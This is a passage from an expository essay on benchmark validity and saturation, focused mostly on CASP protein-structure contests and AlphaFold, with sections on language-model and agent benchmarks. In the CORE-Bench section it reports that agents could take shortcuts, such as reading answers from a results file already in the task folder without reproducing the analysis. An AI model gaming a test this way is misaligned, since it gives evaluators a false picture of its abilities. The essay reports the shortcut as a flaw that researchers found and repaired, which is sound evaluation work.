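Construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and so have to show that a questionnaire measures it. Branford and Kraft describe a framework that separates a loose concept, a precise definition of it for some purpose, an instrument built on that definition, and the measurements the instrument yields. For AlphaFold, the loose concept is protein folding, the definition is what CASP's organisers call the classical problem, the instrument is their contest, and the median GDT_TS of 92.4 is a measurement.

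Critics of AlphaFold who wanted an explanation of folding rejected how the problem was defined, so no score could have satisfied them. Helliwell instead objected to the measure, GDT_TS, because it uses one atom per residue, and a more detailed score could resolve that objection.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one, drawn from a search of 46,114 papers from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts answered a standard list of questions about each paper. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

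The 53.4% figure may be too high, because reviewers could count an author's suggestion that a design captured what users want as evidence of validity. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.524 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid benchmark, but readers have to make the case for it themselves.

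Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition, as an example of how a reasonable-looking test can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model could do well on them and still fail on the same kind of problem with larger numbers. A test can also understate a model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a fixed format, which a model may get wrong even when it has the ability being tested.

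### Repairing a saturated benchmark

If high scores come from faults in a test, fixing the faults should lower the scores. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried this on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools. Each task gives the agent the code and data behind a published paper, and the agent has to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results.

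After one entry scored close to the ceiling on a benchmark of 45 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues reviewed logs of the agents' work, partly with the help of language models. They found 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could complete. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts. For example, an agent could read the answer from a results file already in the folder, without reproducing anything. Saturation helped reveal these problems, because weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose them.

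The repaired version has 39 tasks, ten of them new. The best agent completed all 39, and the next four each completed 38, or 97.4%. The high scores on this benchmark therefore did not depend on the faults. This result supports construct validity more strongly than an argument about the test's design would, because the scores could have fallen sharply after the repair.

Nadgir and colleagues also built a set of 19 tasks, 17 of them from physics, engineering and economics, which the original benchmark did not cover. Twelve agent setups scored between 84.2% and 100%, and the differences among the top five could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the ability extends to new subjects, but the set is so small that even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The last round of quality checks also covered only tasks that agents had failed, and it removed five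 as faulty. The faults may well have been real, but checking only failures can raise scores and cannot lower them.

Two agents both reached 97.4% accuracy, but one cost roughly 60% less than the other. The agents also underestimated their own success. Across repeated runs they succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The accuracy score does not measure this, though it would matter a good deal to a user who cannot check the answers.

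### How many cases, and which ones

A perfect record on a small sample does not rule out failures on other proteins. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that every fold in CASP16, the 2024 round, was predicted. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 54 evaluation units in that round, each a whole protein or a part that the assessors scored separately.

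Let p be the true rate at which predictions miss the fold, and suppose that the 54 units are independent, random draws from the proteins of interest. The chance of seeing no misses at all is (1 − p)⁵⁴. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/54) ≈ 0.054.

A contest of this size with no missed folds rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above 5.4%, or about one protein in 18. If the true rate were 5.4%, such a contest would still show no misses one time in twenty. Yuan and colleagues divide the targets into 74 units, which would lower the limit to 4.0%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 units without a miss.

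The calculation assumes that units are independent, but units from the same protein are not fully independent. The assessors also judged each unit by the best model from any group, so the 5.4% is an upper limit on how often every group misses the same unit. A researcher who runs a single program may see a higher failure rate.

Above all, the limit on the miss rate applies only to proteins like those in the sample. CASP selects its targets from what laboratories have to offer, not at random from nature, so it leaves out proteins that laboratories cannot handle or have not chosen to study. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* states that the success is mainly for targets with at least distant relatives among known structures, and advises caution with truly novel proteins. The 54 successes were on other proteins, so they set no limit on the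 miss rate for these.

Convenience samples are common in other benchmarks too. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items only from data that was easy to get, and 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items.

### Test conditions as part of the claim

The same model can get very different scores on the same cases depending on the setup. ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

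ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI had already noticed this effect with an earlier model and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

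The two scores measure different things, and neither is the true score. The standard setup compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface. The adapted setup measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it, which may matter more to a customer. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and reporting only that the model scored 100% leaves out part of the result.

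Results on CORE-Bench suggest that no single setup suits every model. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that passes tasks to the language model and carries out its commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of the repaired tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another, CORE-Agent. But the only perfect score on the benchmark came from CORE-Agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that one cannot cleanly separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

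Structure prediction and segmentation also have conditions of this kind. Before 2024, for example, CASP always told entrants how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which a researcher studying a new complex may not know. A segmentation model's score can depend on whether the prompt is a click, a box or a phrase. A box drawn around the object largely locates it for the model, so a high score with boxes does not show how well the model would do with phrases.

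### What saturation does establish

Those who defend the word "solved" can reasonably answer these cautions by pointing out that people build a benchmark to catch particular failures, and when the best systems all pass, those failures have become rare, at least on cases like the ones tested. Akhtar and colleagues accept this. They regard saturation as neutral in itself and write that if a benchmark is valid, its saturation means the task can count as solved.

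CASP's history supports the reply. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, assessors in the early rounds mainly asked whether prediction methods were useful at all. Now they mostly ask how close the field is to not needing experiments. A round without a missed fold cannot show that the miss rate is zero, but it rules out the frequent, gross errors that once made predictions hard to use.

A saturated benchmark can also refute a specific forecast. Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, its staff expected AI systems to need far more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone. It had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove general intelligence, and it pointed out that the games, unlike most of the real world,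 have fixed rules and definite goals.

A benchmark score cannot reveal a failure that its scoring rule does not measure. A prediction can get a high GDT_TS even if its side chains, the parts of each amino acid that branch off the backbone, are in the wrong places. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* warns that a correct overall fold does not guarantee accurate side chains or loops. Drug designers often need these parts.

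## Blind contests: single proteins

Moult and other scientists started CASP, the contest that made AlphaFold famous, in 1994. At the time, reports of rapid progress did not match how well prediction methods worked in practice. Lupas and colleagues recall that some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the people making the predictions already knew the structure.

### How a round works

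Every two years, CASP's organisers ask laboratories for protein structures that are nearly finished, or finished but not yet public. They post each protein's sequence on the contest's website. Research groups usually have three weeks to return a predicted structure, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Entrants may submit up to five models of each protein, with the most trusted first. Every model must include error estimates.

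Meanwhile the laboratories send in the coordinates, though not always in time. For the 2022 round they offered 103 structures, according to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*. The organisers released 98 as targets, but five of those still had no structure when scoring began. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. They see a number instead of each group's name, and the latest round's rules bar them from entering the part of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026).

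This procedure prevents two common problems with benchmarks. Developers cannot tune a program to the test, because they do not have the answers. They also cannot choose only the cases that suit their program, because everyone receives the same list. In 2024 the assessors penalized a missing prediction as much as a very bad one, so developers gained nothing by skipping difficult proteins.

A target can still have close relatives in the Protein Data Bank. Yuan and colleagues, who assessed the single proteins in 2024, found that the archive already held a structure with exactly the same sequence as one target. So although entrants in a blind test do not have the laboratory's new structure, some of the proteins may not be new to their programs.

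The way assessors divide large proteins could also hide errors. They score two neighbouring domains as one unit only if most groups placed them correctly relative to each other. Otherwise they score each domain separately, and a wrong angle between the two does not lower the score. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues checked how much this mattered. Of 63 to 68 pairs of touching domains, 50 lay within a single unit. Most of the other contacts were small and looked like artefacts of the experiment. Only two were biologically meaningful and suitable for testing, and the best models had both right, so the rule hid little, at least in that round.

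Blind contests still use small samples, usually a few dozen proteins, and can only include proteins whose structures laboratories can determine. "Single protein" is also a loose description of the 2024 targets. They came from 40 structures, only 11 of which were of proteins on their own. The other 29 were complexes, from which the assessors took individual chains. A chain's shape can depend on its partners, so some of these targets test more than the prediction of a single protein.

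### AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round

Early rounds went badly, and after the second, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Lupas and colleagues describe steady gains up to the fifth round, in 2002, followed by more than a decade of nearly no overall progress. In the 2018 round, the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. The first AlphaFold led that round, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

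In 2020, 97 research groups entered CASP14. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report in their account of the round that AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 and that other groups scored higher on only four targets. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 while the best rival model scored below 60.

The hardest category consisted of proteins with no detectable relative among known structures. About 30% of these targets had a best model with a GDT_TS above 90, and 75% had one at 80 or higher. In the easiest category, every target had a model scoring at least 90. Across the contest's models, a GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 Å, and 80 to about 2.5 Å. Other groups also improved, and the best automatic servers did about as well as the leading entrants of 2018, including the first AlphaFold.

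The margin was so large that the assessors, who knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, considered whether it had cheated. One of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that it had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues could check using a protein from a microbe's membrane. They had held X-ray data from the protein for almost a decade but could not turn the data into a structure. X-ray detectors record the brightness of each spot but not the phase of the waves that made it, and both are needed to calculate where the atoms are. In a method called molecular replacement, a sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply rough phases.

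The organisers added the protein to the contest. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80, and Lupas and colleagues used it to solve the structure. The next best models scored about 55 and were too inaccurate in places to work well. No one could have copied the structure, because it was still unsolved when the predictions were made. The case also illustrates the limit on CASP's targets, since this protein might never have become one if the organisers had waited for the laboratory to solve it unaided.

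### Four years with little change at the top

In the 2022 round, CASP stopped separating targets with a template from those without one. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) found no single group far ahead of the rest. Most of the leaders used AlphaFold 2 in some form. Many had worked on finding more related sequences, which helped with some of the hardest targets.

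The 2024 round, CASP16, took place after DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 as a web server. Even so, in their overview of that round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that GDT_TS for the best model of each unit from any group rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024. The median had already passed 90 in 2020, which left little room for improvement. The main change since then was that fewer units had poor scores.

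The same pattern appears among individual programs. AlphaFold 3's public server and ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold 2, had the same median score in 2024, but ColabFold scored more than ten points lower on seven units, three of them from viruses. The highest-scoring single entrant was Yang-Server, an automatic system that combined AlphaFold with carefully built alignments. It beat AlphaFold 3 slightly, largely because it had fewer bad results.

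Comparing rounds is difficult because each has new targets, and an easier set raises everyone's scores. Yuan and colleagues used ColabFold as a baseline because it had entered both rounds with nearly the same method. They scored models with GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Then they paired each 2024 unit with a 2022 unit on which ColabFold had scored about the same.

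| Average GDT_HA | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single group, before matching | 71.6 | 77.4 |
| ColabFold, before matching | 64.7 | 72.2 |
| ColabFold, matched units | 72.06 | 72.23 |
| Best model from any group, matched units | 80.80 | 81.01 |

The best group's average rose by almost six points, but ColabFold's rose by more, so easier targets could account for the whole gain. On the matched units, the rounds differed by 0.21 points, well within chance (p = 0.92). A second method, which repeatedly drew random samples of 2022 targets, gave a similar result. Among the samples as difficult as the 2024 set, about a third had better results than the 2024 set did.

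Between the two rounds, ColabFold's operators updated its databases and moved to a newer version of AlphaFold 2's parameters, so the yardstick changed slightly. If that made ColabFold more accurate, the 2024 targets would look easier than they were, and the comparison would understate progress. Even so, the comparison is good evidence against a large improvement.

### Is the remaining gap experimental error?

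Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the plateau to experimental error, at least for most single proteins. Outside the contest, *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* also finds "barely any space for further improvements" in the backbone. The lack of improvement in the top results fits this view, as does a separate count by the organisers, in which the share of best models within 1 Å of the experimental structure did not grow over the three rounds.

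But scores could also level off because most entrants use the same technology. In 2024 a majority of the groups that described their methods used AlphaFold 2, and nearly half used AlphaFold 3. If AlphaFold tends to get a certain kind of loop wrong, most entrants will get it wrong too. Either explanation would account for a plateau, so we can't tell from the plateau alone which is right.

The ceiling is also uncertain. In their account of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues put it at a GDT_TS of about 90, because the trend lines from earlier rounds had ended near 90 for the easiest targets. That reflects how well older methods did on easy proteins, not the error in the experiments. The 2020 trend line started at about 95, above the supposed limit. Repeat crystal structures mostly agreed at around 99 in the comparison by Li and colleagues, although it left out the segments that had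 moved most. For a rigid protein with a good crystal structure, a model that scores 91 probably contains some error of its own.

A better test is to compare scores across experiments of different quality. Models in both the 2020 and 2024 rounds agreed better with structures determined at higher resolution, and in 2024 they also agreed better with structures that broke fewer rules of chemical geometry. However, laboratories tend to get their best data from well-studied families of proteins, which are also the easiest to predict. In 2020, 90% of the easiest targets came from higher-resolution X-ray data, while most of the hardest came from poorer X-ray data, electron microscopy or NMR. Kryshtafovych and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of experimental quality from that of target difficulty.

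Some individual disagreements do seem to come from the experiment rather than the model. Daniel Rigden, an assessor in 2020, examined 105 residues in seven proteins where good models differed from the crystal structure. Of these, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their natural position. But loops on a protein's surface often touch a neighbour anyway, so the figure would be more informative alongside the same count for loops that the models predicted correctly.

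In the most convincing cases, a prediction exposed a mistake that the laboratory's own data could confirm. In 2020 a model helped correct an experimental structure in which part of the sequence was out of register. The correction depended on which of two prolines (a type of amino acid) had an unusual bond arrangement, found in only about one proline in 15, and the model predicted this correctly. In 2024 an assessor compared models and experimental structures with the electron microscopy maps and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. These cases show that a prediction can be more accurate than the experimental structure in places, but there are only a few of them, and they do not show how often experimental structures are wrong.

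Other disagreements are clearly prediction errors. Yuan and colleagues describe two small enzyme units with slightly bent helices, but most groups predicted longer, straighter ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold's training data contain too many regular shapes. A related protein in the same round lacked the bends, so the evolutionary evidence may have been misleading too.

The 2024 results for one small viral protein could count for or against the models. The models often predicted a helix where the NMR structure had a flexible loop, but the NMR structure had poor geometry. The assessors think the helix may be a real alternative shape, but nobody has tested this.

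Repeat experiments on each target would be the best way to settle the question. CASP did something close to this in 2024 for the water and ions around an RNA molecule, for which it had two independent studies. The organisers had no such pairs for single proteins, so their conclusion remains an inference, though a plausible one for most targets, particularly compact ones that score above 95.

### What still lowers accuracy

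Size has the largest effect on accuracy. In 2024 the best model scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 units, and only three of these came from targets with fewer than 500 residues. One of the three was an NMR structure, a type that models have matched less well in several rounds. The other 33 units (61%) scored 90 or more. That share is lower than the two thirds reached in 2020, but units have grown since then because assessors now merge more domains.

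Part of the size effect comes from GDT_TS, which compares positions across the whole unit. Suppose a model is perfect except for a hinge in the middle that is off by five degrees, and software aligns one half exactly with the experimental structure. In the other half, an atom 20 Å from the hinge would be about 1.7 Å out of place, and one 100 Å away would be about 8.7 Å out, beyond the loosest cutoff. The same error therefore lowers a long protein's score more than a short one's. The software would reduce this loss by searching for a better fit, but could not eliminate it.

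Predictions of some large proteins do contain significant errors. One 2024 target was a fibre from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. Such fibres are normally long and straight, but both ColabFold and the AlphaFold 3 server tended to predict a bent one. The MULTICOM group used its knowledge of these viruses to fix the problem. It predicted the fibre in three overlapping segments, each of which came out straight, and joined them.

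The evidence on other suspected weak points is thinner:

- **Membrane proteins** scored as well as other proteins, but there were only 15 membrane units in the last three rounds. Even if every one of them had the right fold, a true miss rate of up to 18% would be compatible with the result, by the same calculation as for the 54 units of CASP16.
- **Viral proteins** scored only slightly lower on average, although some of the very worst results were among them.
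- **Proteins with few known relatives** were rare. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the number of related sequences made little difference in 2024, while Yuan and colleagues, using the stricter GDT_HA, found that more relatives went with better models. CASP may have had too few such proteins to detect the drop in accuracy that Jumper and colleagues saw in a much larger set.

Changes in shape also cause errors. Many viruses make one long chain that is later cut into separate proteins, and one 2024 target was a piece of such a chain containing parts of two neighbouring proteins. In the experiment, the end of this piece folded back and joined a sheet. Most models showed it as an extended helix, probably because AlphaFold's predictions change too little when part of a sequence is missing. The Wallner group, one of the few with the correct arrangement, generated a very large number of models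 and was right in four of the five it submitted.

Most single programs got this target wrong, but it still counts toward the finding that no fold was missed in 2024 because those few models were right. More generally, each group came within half a GDT_HA point of the best model on only about 20% of units.

Accuracy also drops where a protein touches its binding partners. For a component of a bacterial defence system, most groups predicted the well-ordered parts correctly but misplaced the loop that binds another protein. Across models with an overall GDT_TS above 80, residues at such contact surfaces scored lower than the rest. The side chains around bound metals and small molecules often matter most for function, and Yuan and colleagues found no notable improvement in predictions of them between 2022 and 2024.

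### Choosing the best model

CASP can also check how well programs estimate their own accuracy, because entrants submit the estimates before the answer is known. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's estimates of its errors along the backbone scored 0.91 on average, where 1 is perfect. Some of its less accurate estimates were for proteins whose experimental structures were in doubt.

Methods for judging other people's models did much worse in a trial that year. CASP's participants had predicted the structures of ten proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19, and had to choose among the models before anyone knew the real structures. Laboratories later determined two of the structures, and AlphaFold's models of them were by far the most accurate. But only one outside method had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one of the ten proteins.

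In the 2024 round, which was a larger test, a team called MassiveFold used AlphaFold 2 and related networks to generate about 8,040 models for most targets, and other groups tried to pick out the best ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues analysed 24 single proteins whose models differed in quality by at least 0.2 on the 0-to-1 lDDT scale. The model with the highest AlphaFold 2 confidence scored a median of about 0.02 below the best model available. The gap was about 0.05 for the best independent methods. AlphaFold's confidence is therefore a good guide to the quality of its own models, at least for a typical target, though a median gives little information about the worst cases.

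Entrants were less successful at ranking the five models they submitted. A random choice would put the best one first 20% of the time, and many leading groups did only slightly better. The most successful, PEZYFoldings, put its best model first for 30 of 74 units, or 41%. A group's five models may be so similar, though, that choosing the second best barely reduces accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues ranked entrants only by their first models, AlphaFold 3's server rose to second place. It also had the most accurate confidence estimates of any entrant.

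Better selection could still improve results. For some targets, MassiveFold's collection contained a more accurate model than any that the competing groups submitted.

### The 2026 round

For CASP17, in 2026, the organisers asked laboratories for the kinds of protein that earlier rounds had tested least: membrane proteins, very large proteins, and proteins with few known relatives, such as those from viruses and parasites. They also stopped testing outside methods for estimating the accuracy of single-protein predictions, because the estimates that come with the predictions had proved consistently reliable.

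Research teams presented their results in Rome in late 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins in both the combined score and overall structural accuracy, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional related sequences, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from the models they produce. The ranking shows that EnsembleFold did better than its rivals, but not how closely its predictions matched the experimental structures.

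Because the organisers sought harder proteins, a lower average absolute score than in 2024 would not mean that the methods had become worse. A fair comparison would again need a program that entered both rounds unchanged.

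## Blind contests: complexes, RNA, drug-like molecules and changing shapes

CASP also tests most of what critics said the 2020 result left out: complexes of several proteins, RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and molecules that take more than one shape. Mohammed AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that most of these cases would become engineering problems now that the single-protein problem was solved. Later rounds tested that prediction, and the results vary greatly by category.

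### Protein complexes

To predict a complex, a program has to get the shape of each chain right and also the way the chains fit together. CASP's organisers score the fit with the interface contact score (ICS), which looks at pairs of residues that touch across the boundary between two chains. If the experimental structure has E such contacts, the model has M, and S of them are the same, then

ICS = 2S / (E + M).

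For example, if the experiment shows 50 contacts and the predicted structure has 60, of which 44 are correct, the score is (2 × 44)/(50 + 60), or 0.80. Predicting contacts everywhere does not help, because each false contact increases the denominator.

The large improvement came in 2022, after DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained on complexes. Most entrants built on it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* that entrants produced at least one successful model for 31% of complexes in 2020 and for 90% (37 of 41) in 2022. The standard for success was lenient, since a model only had to score above 0.5 out of 1 on each of four measures. Even so, extending a known method nearly tripled the success rate in two years, which is the best support AlQuraishi's forecast has received.

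CASP had 40 complexes in 2024. The best models from any group, one per complex, had a mean and median ICS of about 0.8. Kryshtafovych and colleagues have no measurement of the experimental ceiling for this score, but they think it is probably higher, which would mean some real error remains. But most groups failed on about half of the complexes, scoring below 0.5 on DockQ, another measure of interface quality that runs from 0 to 1.

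Zhang and colleagues tested whether predictions of complexes had improved between 2022 and 2024. Like the assessors of single proteins, they used ColabFold as a baseline. With antibody complexes left out, the best group's average DockQ rose from 0.55 to 0.59. ColabFold's rose by the same amount, from 0.43 to 0.47, which suggests that the 2024 targets were easier. When the assessors matched targets by difficulty, the best models averaged 0.67 in 2022 and 0.72 in 2024, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.29). But when they drew many random samples of 2022 targets, very few of the samples similar in difficulty to the 2024 targets had better results. They conclude that progress was moderate. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because more groups beat ColabFold in 2024, so the best model came from a larger pool of good ones.

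One target was made of six copies of an enzyme from the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, arranged around a large empty space. Most models closed up the space because AlphaFold tends to predict compact structures. Another target had 27 chains of two kinds, which touch each other in four different ways, and no group got the arrangement right. Large complexes generally scored worse than small ones, and small interfaces between different proteins were harder to predict than large ones.

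In another case, the Yang group got around the problem by giving the program only part of the protein. The target was LRRK2, a very large human protein, bound to a regulatory partner. The interface scored about 0.4 when the program was given all of LRRK2, and above 0.75 when it was given only the 154 residues around the binding site. The program could evidently find the interface, but including the rest of the chain made the prediction worse. A researcher who does not know where the partner binds would have to search for the right segment.

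### When the number of copies is unknown

In 2024 CASP's organisers first released 28 of the 40 complexes without saying how many copies of each chain they contained, which entrants had previously been told at the outset. The best groups got the numbers right in their preferred model for more than 70% of these 28. But most of the 28 were simple, such as one copy each of two proteins, and guessing a simple combination is often right because such complexes are common in the PDB.

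To work out how many copies of each protein a complex contained, entrants mainly relied on related structures, which sometimes misled them. Two targets each consisted of one viral and one human protein, but a close relative in the PDB had two copies of each, and many groups wrongly predicted the same for the targets. The alternative is to model the complex with different numbers of copies and keep the version with the highest confidence score. Many groups correctly predicted a ring of six copies of a viral protein that had no detectable template.

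After CASP revealed the numbers, more than half of the 22 strongest groups improved their average DockQ by over 0.05. Some of that gain may have come from a second attempt, but most probably came from the new information. Scores from earlier rounds therefore overstate the accuracy a researcher could expect when starting from sequences alone.

### Antibodies and nanobodies

An antibody is an immune protein that binds to a particular molecule, called its antigen. A nanobody is a much smaller version, derived from animals such as llamas. Many drugs are antibodies, so the complexes these proteins form with their antigens are important in practice. They are also the protein complexes on which AlphaFold has done worst.

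The likely reason is that an important clue, paired mutations, is missing. These mutations can reveal contacts between two proteins, as they do within a single chain, but only if the proteins have evolved together. An antibody's binding loops develop within a single animal in response to an infection or a vaccine, so they have no such shared history with the antigen.

CASP had eight of these targets in 2022 and eight in 2024. The best group's average DockQ was 0.50 in 2022 and 0.47 in 2024, but ColabFold's fell from 0.21 to 0.05, so the second set was evidently harder. Wallner and Zheng, two of the strongest groups of 2022, entered again in 2024 with improved versions of their methods. In 2022 each produced an acceptable model (a DockQ of at least 0.23) for five targets. In 2024 Wallner did so for one target and Zheng for two.

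The winner in 2024, a group called kozakovvajda, produced acceptable models for five of the eight. It began with docking, an older technique that treats two molecules as solid shapes, tries them against each other in many positions and estimates the energy of each. The group generated billions of positions, refined the best with simulations and AlphaFold-Multimer, and chose among the results by AlphaFold-Multimer's confidence. AlphaFold also supplied the shapes of the separate proteins, so the method is closer to a hybrid, though Zhang and colleagues present it as an alternative to methods based on AlphaFold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that it is unclear how much the traditional part contributed. With only eight targets, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 24% and 91%.

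The public AlphaFold 3 server made only five models per target, so Zhang and colleagues ran a local copy of the program and generated 5,000. The model with the highest confidence score was decent (a DockQ of at least 0.49) for only two of the eight targets. Picking the best of the 5,000 by comparison with the experimental structure gave a decent model for five. AlphaFold 3 therefore had two separate problems. For three targets it generated a decent model but gave a worse one a higher confidence score, and for another three it generated no decent model.

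For one nanobody, none of the groups' submissions was acceptable, and neither were any of the more than 13,000 models from AlphaFold 3 and the MassiveFold team. The nanobody touches its antigen at a small site on a long coil, but the models mostly placed it against a different part of the protein, where it could make more contact. In *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, the laboratories that supplied the structures are more encouraging about the other cases, and they judged models of two antibodies bound to viral proteins to be accurate enough for biological interpretation.

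### RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, called bases. Some RNA molecules carry the instructions for making proteins, and others fold into shapes that let them do other jobs, such as speeding up reactions. The bases form pairs. Standard pairs, called Watson-Crick pairs, form double helices, and non-standard pairs help hold the helices in position relative to one another.

CASP introduced RNA in 2022 with 12 targets and had 42 in 2024. When the PDB had no related structure to use as a template, almost all submissions had poor accuracy. The best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones, which assemble structures from physical rules and known fragments, and results had not visibly improved since 2022. Vfold, the highest-scoring group, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3 and did better than the AlphaFold 3 server alone.

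The models usually get the helices right but the connections between them wrong. For one target, the closest model reproduced nearly all of the standard base pairs but none of the six non-standard ones, and it added a non-standard pair that does not exist. Such a model can look plausible even when its helices point in the wrong directions. Predictions for sixteen further targets, which combined RNA or DNA with protein, also scored poorly, mainly because the RNA part was wrong.

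A second blind contest, RNA-Puzzles, has run since before CASP included RNA, and its organisers have reached similar conclusions. *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, a 2026 talk by Miao and Westhof, lists the errors that recent programs still make: a wrong overall arrangement, missing non-standard base pairs, and physically impossible features such as knots and colliding atoms. It describes AlphaFold 3 as "not much better" than other methods. Even predicting which bases pair can be difficult. For one RNA with an unusual pairing pattern, the best of six programs found 14 of the 27 pairs.

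Miao and Westhof also report that a template-based method won a recent blind RNA competition on Kaggle, a website for public data science contests. In its plans for 2026, CASP cited the competition as evidence against claims that deep learning had solved the structures of nucleic acids (RNA and DNA). According to the organisers, both template-based and deep learning methods "fail badly" without related structures.

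### Drug-like molecules

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein. Researchers call the bound molecule a ligand and call its position and shape in the protein its pose. CASP first tested predictions of poses in 2022, mostly with natural substances and metal ions. The 2024 test was much more relevant to drugs because the organisers obtained unpublished data from two drug companies, Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia.

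The assessors scored 229 poses on five proteins. They had started with five more, but removed them after learning in February 2025 that the structures had become public well before the deadline. Of the 229 poses, 189 (83%) involve a single enzyme, autotaxin, so the set has little variety for its size. The PDB already held structures of nearly all the proteins, often with similar molecules bound.

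*Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) used a version of lDDT, scored from 0 to 1, that compares the distances between the ligand and the surrounding protein atoms. The best entrants averaged 0.69, and methods that started from similar known complexes did particularly well. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80, but it was not an entrant because nobody outside DeepMind could use it for such molecules during the contest. The assessors ran it themselves for comparison. A fixed, automatic program cannot take advantage of answers its operators know, so the result is nearly as informative as a contest entry would have been.

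Whether AlphaFold 3's poses are good enough depends on the threshold. Computational chemists usually accept an RMSD of at most 2.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy a chemist deciding which compound to make next, and consider 1 Å more realistic. A shift of 2.5 Å is longer than a carbon-carbon bond and can put part of a drug next to the wrong part of the protein.

AlphaFold 3's median RMSD was just over 1 Å, and its mean was nearly 2 Å. One very bad pose in a small set can cause a gap like this. For example, eight poses with errors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 7.5 Å have a median of 1.05 Å and a mean of 1.86 Å. Seven of the eight pass at 2.5 Å, but only four pass at 1 Å. On the real targets, about half of AlphaFold 3's poses also passed at 1 Å.

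AlphaFold 3 produced many very bad poses, but these molecules do not seem impossible to predict, since at least one group submitted an accurate pose for almost every target. A researcher who ran several programs could therefore do better than with AlphaFold 3 alone, provided they had a reliable estimate of accuracy for choosing among the poses.

The comparison with older methods favours AlphaFold 3, though the size of its advantage is uncertain. The assessors also ran AutoDock Vina, a respected docking program, which did relatively poorly, mainly because of weak results on one of the four company datasets. They gave it only one shape of each protein, which may have held it back. Gilson and colleagues also report that the human entrants did about as well as those in an earlier series of blind contests, the Drug Design Data Resource, so the advance is clearest for AlphaFold 3.

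Only one of the 229 poses tested a truly unfamiliar case. The protein, WDR55, had no well-characterised binding site, and the complex had a similarity score of zero to anything in the PDB. One group predicted the pose accurately, but a single molecule gives almost no information about how often such predictions succeed.

### Binding strength

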